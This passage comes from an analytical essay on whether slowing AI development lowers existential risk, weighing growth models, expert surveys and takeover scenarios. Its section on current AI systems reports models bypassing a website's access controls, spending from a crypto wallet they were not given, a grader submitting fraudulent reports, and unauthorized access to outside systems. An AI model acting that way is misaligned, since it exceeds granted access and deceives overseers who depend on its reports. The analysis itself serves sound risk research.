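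The danger also depends on when the stagnation begins. A civilization that stopped just after inventing a cheap weapon of mass destruction, but before inventing a defence against it, would be in far more danger than one that stopped ten years earlier. *h* could therefore be higher or lower, and treating it as constant is a simplification that becomes harder to defend the longer the stagnation lasts.

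### Why faster growth can reduce total risk

A growing civilization faces risks too, so even a correct figure for the danger during stagnation overstates the danger that stagnation adds. If growth left the yearly risk at 0.1% forever, catastrophe would be practically certain in the long run with or without stagnation. Stagnation makes long-term survival less likely only if growth would eventually have made the world safer.

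Trammell and Aschenbrenner built their model around this comparison. They first assume that yearly risk depends only on the level of technology a civilization has reached. Each level combines dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, with protective ones, such as making vaccines quickly. Their risk figure covers all human-made causes, including AI, so it is broader than *h*.

Total risk, *X*, is the sum over all technology levels of

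yearly risk at that level × years spent at that level

and the chance of surviving indefinitely is exp(−*X*). Faster progress does not change the yearly risk at any level, but it reduces the years spent there.

Suppose a civilization must spend 100 years at a risk of 0.1% a year and then 100 years at 0.3%, after which it is safe. Then *X* is 0.4, and the civilization's chance of survival is 67%. If it moves through both periods twice as fast, *X* falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 82%. People alive at the time might still think speed had made things worse, because the more dangerous period would begin 50 years sooner.

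If the civilization stops permanently during either period, *X* grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Going back to an earlier, safer level does not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Yearly risk might be much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the dirty phase of industrialization again, and repeating this enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

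Faster progress cannot increase total risk under these assumptions. If the world is on course to become safe, faster progress makes it safe sooner. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain unless a permanent increase in speed prevents it. The argument doesn't show that the world is on course to become safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that relying on the argument alone would mean accelerating in "blind hope".

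The argument also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which yearly risk equals *A* ÷ (1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is time. Technology raises risk, while safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. If *A* grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + *t*, total risk is finite and civilization may survive, but if it grows in proportion to (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, total risk is infinite and survival is impossible.

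The counterexample describes what AI risk prioritizers fear, that AI's abilities will improve faster than anyone learns to control them. The main result therefore applies to AI only if safety research would speed up along with everything else.

### Why richer societies might become safer

To explain why the world might become safer, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add safety spending to the model. A society can keep a share *x* of the consumption that its technology makes possible and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. With the values they use in their simulation, yearly risk is proportional to

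*A* × *x*²

so better technology raises risk unless society responds. If technology doubles and society puts the whole gain into safety, *x* halves. Risk is then multiplied by 2 and divided by 4, so it falls by half while people consume as much as before.

A poor society has little reason to spend on safety, because extra consumption is worth a great deal to it. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, since there is a better future to lose. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes Aschenbrenner's original version of the argument, in which faster growth makes people rich sooner, so they shift resources to safety sooner. Expecting faster growth also makes people more careful now.

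The result depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people consume more, which economists measure with a parameter γ. In the simulation, γ is 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics, so the value of an extra dollar falls by about 65% each time consumption doubles. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, faster growth can bring the eventual catastrophe sooner.

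The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. With technology growing at 2% a year, risk reaches about 0.1% a year today, peaks at just under 0.2% around 2049 and then declines slowly. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. Suddenly moving all technology ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

These figures also give an estimate of how much danger stagnation adds. If risk stayed at 0.1% a year during a stagnation and then followed the original path, the overall chance of survival would be 65% multiplied by the chance of surviving the stagnation. In MacAskill's illustration, the chance of surviving the stagnation is 74%, so the overall chance would fall to about 48%. Stagnation would therefore add about 17 percentage points of risk. This is less than the 26% risk during the stagnation itself,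 because some of the worlds that suffered a catastrophe then would have suffered one later anyway.

A short halt would add much less danger. Aschenbrenner warned in the original abstract that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity", but in the later simulation, halting all technology for a year lowers the chance of survival by less than 0.07 percentage points. By comparison, a year of delay gained a full percentage point in the earlier example, where AI catastrophe risk was 20% and fell by 5% a year. Delaying AI alone would probably reduce the chance of survival even less than halting all technology, since other technologies would keep advancing.

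Permanently slow growth is much more dangerous in the model, even if growth never stops. With the simulation's values, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Under Jones's equation with a constant population, it grows with the cube root of time. A civilization without AI could therefore grow slowly forever and still be certain to destroy itself eventually. In the model, though, persuading society to care more about the future makes safety policy more careful in much the same way as making society richer does.

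All these results assume that society chooses the level of safety spending that is best by its own standards, which governments often fail to do. One participant in the forum discussion objected that competitive dynamics between rival states could "really change things". A rich country that fears losing a war may build dangerous weapons even if it has little need for extra consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. People who prioritize AI risk would say that the race to build AI is a failure of this kind.

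The main result of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper concerns accelerating technology in general, and they say explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Growth makes the world safer in their model largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. Faster, please! concludes from the paper that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all, which is a stronger claim than the paper supports.

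### When speed itself is dangerous

The danger discussed so far comes from having a technology. Spending less time at each level of technology reduces that danger, but it does not help in the same way with transition risk, which comes from moving to a new level.

In the earlier example, ten steps that each carried a 1% risk added up to the same total risk at either pace. Doubling the pace doubles the number of steps each year, and so the yearly risk, but halves the number of years. Merely running a fixed list of risky experiments sooner therefore leaves their cumulative risk unchanged.

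The cancellation fails if yearly risk rises more than proportionally with speed. This could happen if experiments interact, or if people supervising several at once make more mistakes. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk and halves the number of years, total transition risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent the relationship between speed and yearly risk with an exponent on speed. Without a policy response, acceleration lowers total transition risk if the exponent is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1 and raises it above 1.

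When there is also background risk, going slowly adds danger by prolonging exposure to it. In this invented example, transition risk per year rises with the square of speed. Crossing a dangerous stretch of technology at the present speed adds 0.04 to *X* from background risk and 0.16 from transition risk.

| Speed (present = 1) | Background part of *X* | Transition part of *X* | Chance of catastrophe |
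|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (permanent halt) | no limit | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.016 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 29% |

The safest speed here is half the current one. Going slower than that exposes civilization to background risk for too long, while going faster makes the experiments too dangerous. If the two starting figures were swapped, the safest speed would be twice the current one.

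In the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the trade-off can make the risk-minimizing growth rate finite, but that the rate stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, a post on a business site). In the abstract, they add that this rate "may easily be high". When growth is below that rate, faster progress increases consumption and reduces total risk.

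The new abstract is more cautious than the 2024 paper, which concluded that concern for long-term survival should typically motivate faster development. A positive growth rate rules out only a permanent standstill, so someone who wants AI to advance at half its present speed for a decade can agree with the whole abstract.

If danger came only from new experiments, a permanent halt would be the safest choice, because risk would be zero while technology stood still. The conference slides for the 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make this explicit. Stagnation is therefore dangerous only if existing technology can cause an existential catastrophe. It probably can, but if *h* is closer to 0.003% than to 0.1%, the danger accumulates very slowly.

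Safety policy can make speed less harmful, because faster progress gives society a reason to spend more on protection. In the 2024 model, once safety spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers total transition risk as long as the exponent on speed is below 5, given the simulation's values for the other parameters. But the model assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens does. Some measures don't work that way, such as protective equipment, which has to be bought for each laboratory. Before safety spending begins, around 2049 in the simulation, the limit is still 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat that late start as a quirk of their simple equation, and they call their analysis of transition risk far from thorough.

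### Whether standing still can be safer

Aschenbrenner's earlier essay stated the accelerationist conclusion in its boldest form, that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". In the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one participant asked what would follow if humanity were still near the bottom of the rising part of the risk curve, fairly safe for now but with a much more dangerous period ahead. Another replied that going faster reduces the area under the curve even if risk rises at first. The first participant suspected that this would no longer hold if the peak were high enough.

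Delaying a dangerous period of development lowers humanity's chance of survival, however dangerous that period is, if humanity will go through it anyway and the delay doesn't make it safer. Suppose the yearly risk today is 0.01% and the dangerous period carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. At today's risk, stagnation would take about 2,200 years to accumulate the same 20%. But a civilization that waited 2,200 years and then went through the dangerous period would face both risks, and its chance of surviving would be 64% instead of 80%.

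The objection is much stronger for someone with a shorter time horizon. By a rough calculation from the 2024 simulation, a civilization that froze its technology today would be more likely than a growing one to still exist at any date in the next two centuries. The growing civilization would have the better odds only later, because its risk would have fallen while the frozen one's kept accumulating. An accelerationist who appeals to this model is asking people to accept more danger for generations in return for a safer distant future. The person-affecting view gives no weight to that future, so on that view the survival odds in the model favor freezing technology, although lost income and deaths from disease count against it.

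Stagnation can also be the better choice if catastrophe is unavoidable in the long run. At a risk of 0.01% a year, a civilization would last ten thousand years on average. Moving to a level of technology with a permanent risk of 1% a year would reduce that to a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognize this possibility for values of γ below 1.

AI also complicates the reply, because it may arrive well before the long-term benefits of growth do. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's early draft noted that faster growth seems to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years of one of its graphs. If AI arrives within that century and settles humanity's future, for good or ill, the safer period that was supposed to make up for the added risk might never come. Another commenter answered that a richer society might spend more on AI safety, and that the resources devoted to safety matter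 more than the number of years available.

That answer is reasonable, but it applies equally to delay, which helps only if people use the time to make the crossing safer. At a background risk of 0.01% a year, waiting ten years adds about 0.1 percentage points of danger, so the delay would lower total risk if it cut the 20% risk of the crossing to below about 19.9%.

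## How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe

The 20% risk in that example is invented. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the real risk ranging from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records estimates that three researchers gave in 2026, which are hard to compare because they answer different questions. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years,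 assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger might agree with either of the others if he answered the same question. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25%, which Scher and colleagues quote, is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction.

### What surveys and forecasting panels found

AI researchers as a group give lower figures. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them. For one question, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no date specified. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the wording,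 between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The wording made little difference to the median. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5% and the other produced 10%. Who chose to answer may matter more, since only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the existential-risk perspective. If other skeptics did the same, the median for the whole field could be below 5%.

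People who already take an interest in the subject give much higher estimates. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly different version of the 2023 question before the event began, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. Epoch AI found that three-quarters of the participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025, whom it likens to junior AI professionals, gave more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from AI that matches people at most work. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted researchers' worries by topic, and existential risk was not in the top ten. This is consistent with a median of 5%, since a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

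More recently, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate as 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Such an event would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population. The estimates also exclude cases where an AI takes permanent control without killing many people.

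Estimates are far higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The first panel put the chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than about one in four. Some of the gap arises because the risks in the 2025 study overlap and include gradual harms such as unemployment, but the study's figures are still a poor guide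 to *p*.

Discussion between the two sides has not settled the disagreement either. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discuss their views. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Track records don't show which group to believe. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts and superforecasters on 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate over those three years, it might not be better at judging an unprecedented event decades away.

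The table lists these figures alongside three older ones from 2022, all for a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
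| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptics | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover | This century | 3% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover | By 2100 | 25% |
| Lifland, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover | This century | 35% |

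None of these estimates is quite *p*, the risk if advanced AI is launched at a given date. A forecast for the century also includes futures in which such AI never arrives. MacAskill gave transformative AI only about a 33% chance by 2100, and dividing his 3% by that chance gives a risk of about 9% if it does arrive. The same calculation gives about 31% for Samotsvety and 44% for Lifland. Lifland's overall estimate is twelve times MacAskill's, but his estimate for a world with advanced AI is only about five times as high. If MacAskill raised his chance of transformative AI to 90% and kept the 9%, his overall estimate would rise from 3% to 8%.

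### Carlsmith's six steps

Lifland based his 35% mainly on a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps. He estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, so multiplying the six gives the probability of the whole path. The steps concern AI that outperforms people at tasks important for gaining power, makes plans and acts on them, and understands the world well enough for those plans to work against people.

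1. **Timelines.** Building such AI becomes possible and affordable.
2. **Incentives.** Companies and governments have strong reasons to build and deploy it.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** Making versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making versions that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures.** Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage.
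5. **Disempowerment.** Some of them permanently take power from all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith asked about the risk of catastrophe by 2070, and Lifland changed the date to 2100. The table below gives Lifland's probabilities and two hypothetical variations. One doubles the chance that each step fails, for example from 10% to 20%, and the other halves it.

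| Step | Lifland | Twice the doubt | Half the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Incentives | 85% | 70% | 92.5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 50% | 87.5% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 97.5% |
| **All six** | **35%** | **9%** | **61%** |

If we double the probability Lifland gives to each step being false, every step is still at least 50% likely, but the overall estimate falls to about a quarter of his. Even taking ten percentage points off the probability of each step lowers the overall estimate to 16%. The estimates of people who worked with the report varied about as much as the table suggests. Carlsmith first estimated 5% by 2070 and later raised this to more than 10%. Two reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, gave 65% and more than 77%. Lifland could imagine settling anywhere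 between 10% and 90% after more thought.

He expected alignment to be difficult because controlling an agent much more capable than oneself seems very hard, and his main hope was that weaker AI could help with the research. At the disempowerment step, he thought few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to take over. He left a 20% chance that humanity would avoid disempowerment after damage on that scale, partly because it might frighten governments into acting. Someone who expects an early disaster to bring effective controls would put that chance much higher.

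Many people object that multiplying a long list of steps makes almost anything look improbable, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, but splitting the same story into eight steps at 80% gives 17%. People also tend to forget what the earlier steps imply when they judge the later ones. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it must be powerful and the safeguards must have failed, so disempowerment is more likely than it looks from today. The list also covers only one path to catastrophe, and leaves out others, such as terrorists using an AI that obeys them perfectly.

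Defenders of the method reply that these are mistakes in using it, which careful forecasters can avoid. Someone who splits an 80% step in two should give each half about 90%, which leaves the product almost unchanged. Kokotajlo and Soares reviewed the same six-step argument and still reached high figures, so the format does not always produce a low answer. Estimating *p* in a single step would require the same underlying judgments and make it harder to see which of them two people disagree about. Careful forecasting does not solve the problem of the missing paths, because even a perfect estimate of this product would be lower than the total risk from AI.

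### Evidence from current AI systems

Developers and outside evaluators now have much evidence about how AI agents behave that forecasters lacked in 2022. Most of it is relevant to the alignment step, but less of it than one might hope helps in estimating *p*.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if something went wrong. METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.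 They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

This verdict is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it is little evidence about *p*, which concerns AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe. If today's models are safe because they are weak, that protection disappears as they improve. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's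 early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases of misalignment in its models, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. A third, which OpenAI used to grade other models, tried to submit fraudulent reports. Most of the 19 cases date from May and June, and OpenAI took months to find or publish them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that internal use of a long-running model produced failures that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused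 access and added new tests and monitoring.

Nobody died in these cases, the models were mostly trying too hard to finish assigned tasks, and OpenAI learned from the failures. An accelerationist can reasonably say that developers need to use such systems to find their faults. But this works only if developers notice a failure in time to correct it, and here they often took months to notice. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who explains that automated graders probably rewarded cheating they had failed to detect, which made more cheating likely. A much more capable model with the same habits might leave developers no time to correct it.

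The number of incidents doesn't yield a probability either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and no others of similar severity. The search was deliberately broad, and only about 9 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. Dividing four by either total would give the rate of one kind of failure in one generation of models, not the probability of a takeover, which would have to succeed only once.

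Such evidence can change the probability of one of Carlsmith's steps. Suppose that incidents like these are three times as likely if alignment is hard as they are if it is easy. Lifland's probability that alignment is hard would then rise from 75% to 90%, and his overall estimate from 35% to 42%. Someone who thinks that competent companies would have such incidents whether alignment is hard or easy should not change the estimate.

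### The part of the risk that depends on speed

The full value of *p* matters when the choice is between AI now and AI never, but when the alternative is AI later, only the amount by which delay would lower *p* matters. If *p* is 20% for a launch today and 15% for a launch in ten years, waiting removes five percentage points of risk, and the other fifteen remain either way. Someone who thinks a ten-year delay would lower *p* from 60% to 59% therefore has less reason to wait than someone who expects it to fall from 20% to 15%.

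Most published estimates combine the two parts. Ord's estimate of about 10% for this century already assumes that humanity will put serious effort into making AI safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points this out and guesses that superintelligence created immediately, in 2022, would have carried a risk of about 50%. Safety work accounts for only part of the 40-point difference, because Ord's 10% also allows for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive this century. Still, a forecast like Ord's would understate the risk of launching now, because it assumes safety work that nobody has done yet.

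The 2026 expert panel came closer to isolating the effect of speed. Its median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was eight points higher with rapid progress than with slow, and forecasters on both sides explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the two scenarios also differ in what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one it is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. Some of the eight-point difference may therefore come from futures in which very powerful AI never arrives. The difference supports a temporary delay only to the extent that it comes from futures in which such AI arrives later and more safely. A government-imposed slowdown could also have different effects from one that happens because research turns out to be hard.

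Slowing down can even raise *p*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Bostrom's distinction between state risk and transition risk to AI development. Existing models create state risk, and each move to a stronger model creates transition risk. If a company takes twice as long to make the same advance and does no extra safety work, the transition risk stays the same and the state risk doubles.

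Gan starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control if development runs at full speed. The estimate covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, because 1 − exp(−1.39) is about 0.75. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of this hazard comes from each source. Doubling the time would double the hazard from only one source, raising the total to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%. Extra safety work would have to cut the hazard from both sources by a third to bring the chance back to 75%. If it halved them, the chance would fall to 65%. The part of *p* that speed can change therefore depends on how much safety work people do in the extra time and how dangerous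 existing AI is.

### Extinction, takeover and AI successors

The word "catastrophe" covers some outcomes that are much worse than others. AI might kill everyone. It might take permanent control but leave many people alive, perhaps in comfort. Or it might replace humanity with AI systems whose own lives have some value. These differences matter for Carlsmith's catastrophe step, because humanity's loss of power is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of what the future could have been worth.

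MacAskill treats the distinction between takeover and extinction as important. In passages that Lifland quotes, MacAskill argues that some takeovers would leave humans alive, that AI agents would carry on a civilization of their own, and that how good it would be is an open question. Lifland accepts the distinction but thinks it hardly matters in practice. He is 90% confident that more than nine in ten misaligned takeovers would either kill everyone or be about as bad, because most of the possible sets of values an AI might have would lead to a future with almost nothing that people care about.

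The expected harm from an AI takeover depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20%, and half of takeovers kill everyone while the rest leave people alive but powerless. If living under AI control is a quarter as bad for existing people as dying, then on the person-affecting view the expected harm equals that of a 12.5% risk of extinction. On the impersonal view it stays close to 20%, because humanity permanently loses its prospects in both cases. If the AI civilization were worth half as much as the human future it replaced, the impersonal figure would fall to 10%. Whether AI lives would have any such value is a moral question that forecasters cannot answer.

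People could also use obedient AI to set up a dictatorship that never ends. This would be an existential catastrophe if it were bad enough, but Carlsmith's steps don't cover it because the AI does what its owners want. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave roughly a 25% chance that rapid AI progress would be followed by two of the eight largest democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040. Countries can recover from authoritarian rule, so this figure is not an estimate of *p*. It complicates Thiel's warning that restraining AI leads to centralized control, because the forecasters who expected the most backsliding thought rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance and repression.

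## How much safety extra time buys

A delay lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe only if people make AI safer while they wait. In the simplest model, the risk of launching *t* years from now is

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ × exp(−*rt*)

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate of safety progress. The table applies three rates to a starting risk of 20%.

| *r* per year | Risk after one year | Risk after five years | Time for the risk to halve |
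|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 19.0% | 69 years |
| 10% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 7 years |
| 50% | 12.1% | 1.6% | 17 months |

The formula compounds continuously, so an *r* of 50% removes 39% of the risk in the first year rather than half. Bostrom instead gives the share of the remaining risk removed each year, and a share of 50% corresponds to an *r* of 69%.

Waiting can improve humanity's odds even if *r* is low. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs safety progress against the background risk that builds up while we wait. With an AI risk of 20% and the illustrative background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting improves the odds in this kind of calculation whenever *r* is above about 0.4% a year.

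At low rates, though, the gain is tiny. If *r* is 1%, the first year of delay adds about 0.12 percentage points to the chance of survival. A policy that raised the chance of a long stagnation by one percentage point would cancel that gain if such a stagnation were an eighth as bad as extinction. If *r* is 50%, the first year adds almost 8 points, and the stagnation risk from a one-year delay would hardly matter. Nobody has measured *r*, so people on both sides have to argue about what would make it high or low.

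### What could make progress fast

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that an AI takeover is probably less likely in the later two. More people and money would be available for safety work by then. The effective altruism movement, to which many safety researchers belong, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large. Researchers could also draw on eight to eighteen more years of progress in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics.

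Forethought also expects AI to improve more gradually in the later futures. Many plans for preventing an AI takeover rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, find security holes in important computer systems and help with alignment research. These plans work better when the stronger models are only slightly ahead.

But deliberately delaying AI may not bring all the benefits of AI arriving late on its own. If AI arrives late, one reason to expect it to improve gradually is that progress turned out to be difficult. Postponing AI does not make progress more difficult, so a government that does this should not count on that part of the benefit. Forethought also points out that today's models may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing and so acquire a deep understanding of human values. A long delay might give a more dangerous method time to replace them.

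Many safeguards are not technical. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. The dangers they list include malicious use of an obedient AGI and a war that one country starts to stop another from getting it. Legislatures, diplomats and the public need time to agree on rules, such as a treaty between the United States and China. Better machine learning will not produce that agreement, and faster AI does not speed it up by much. A delay could therefore reduce *p* even in years when alignment research made no progress.

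### What could make progress slow

Accelerationists can reasonably reply that alignment research depends on frontier models, the most capable ones that exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this, although they oppose racing: results from weak models may not hold for strong ones, and strong models can do much of the research themselves. If the dependence were complete, researchers who had only today's models to study during a delay would learn almost nothing about the dangerous ones, and *r* would stay near zero until those models arrived.

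They answer that speed also shortens the time available to study each model. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each model before the next one appears. Slower development gives them the same sequence of models and more time with each. Safety research's dependence on frontier models is therefore a strong argument against stopping too early but a weak one against going more slowly.

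Another problem with a full stop is that computing power keeps accumulating. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could improve during a pause and produce an explosive advance when it ends, in a world that has had no chance to get used to weaker AI. In Gan's model, however, a 12-month pause early in development lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company resumes with more computing power and spends less time at each dangerous level. This result assumes that taking a step faster does not make the step more dangerous. Even on that assumption, a pause late in development raises the risk, because the company spends the pause running a model that is already dangerous.

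A delay might also shift development to less careful developers. Suppose a year's delay would lower a careful company's risk from 20% to 15%, but might allow a rival to launch first with a system that carries a 40% risk. If the chance of the rival launching first is 30%, the overall risk rises to 22.5%. The delay reduces the overall risk only if that chance is below 20%.

Bostrom lists several related ways a pause could backfire. A national security exemption could push AI work into the military, where there is less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. Badly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. A pause that came too early might seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. These effects depend on how governments design the pause, and a simple value of *r* leaves them out.

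### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is and how much time it provides for safety work.

- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly and under control.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years, which developers use for safety work.
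- **Plan C:** The leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then quickly hands further work over to AI.
- **Plan D:** A company's leaders show little interest, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the most useful thing to do is to build political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If time alone explained the difference, *r* would be about 24% a year for ten years.

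The ten extra years almost certainly do not account for all of the reduction in risk under Plan A. A world that could carry out Plan A would also have governments that cooperate, companies that accept controls and far more people working on safety. If those conditions would bring the risk down to 20% without any delay, the ten years would account only for the fall from 20% to 7%, an *r* of about 10%. Ten extra years under the conditions of Plan E might achieve very little, because hardly anyone would be using them to work on safety.

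Greenblatt advises concentrating on Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of company staff and leaders in them. Neither plan offers more than a few months of lead time, so someone who accepts his figures can think safety work is extremely valuable without thinking a long delay is achievable.

### Why the timing of a pause matters

The formula treats every year of waiting as equally productive. Bostrom thinks safety work will speed up sharply once developers have an AGI system ready to launch, because they can then study the real system and use its abilities in their research. He expects progress to slow later because developers will solve the easiest problems first. He divides the time once the system is ready into four phases and gives a rate of safety progress for each. The last column of the table applies these rates to a risk of 20%.

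| Phase | Length | Risk removed per year | Equivalent *r* | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
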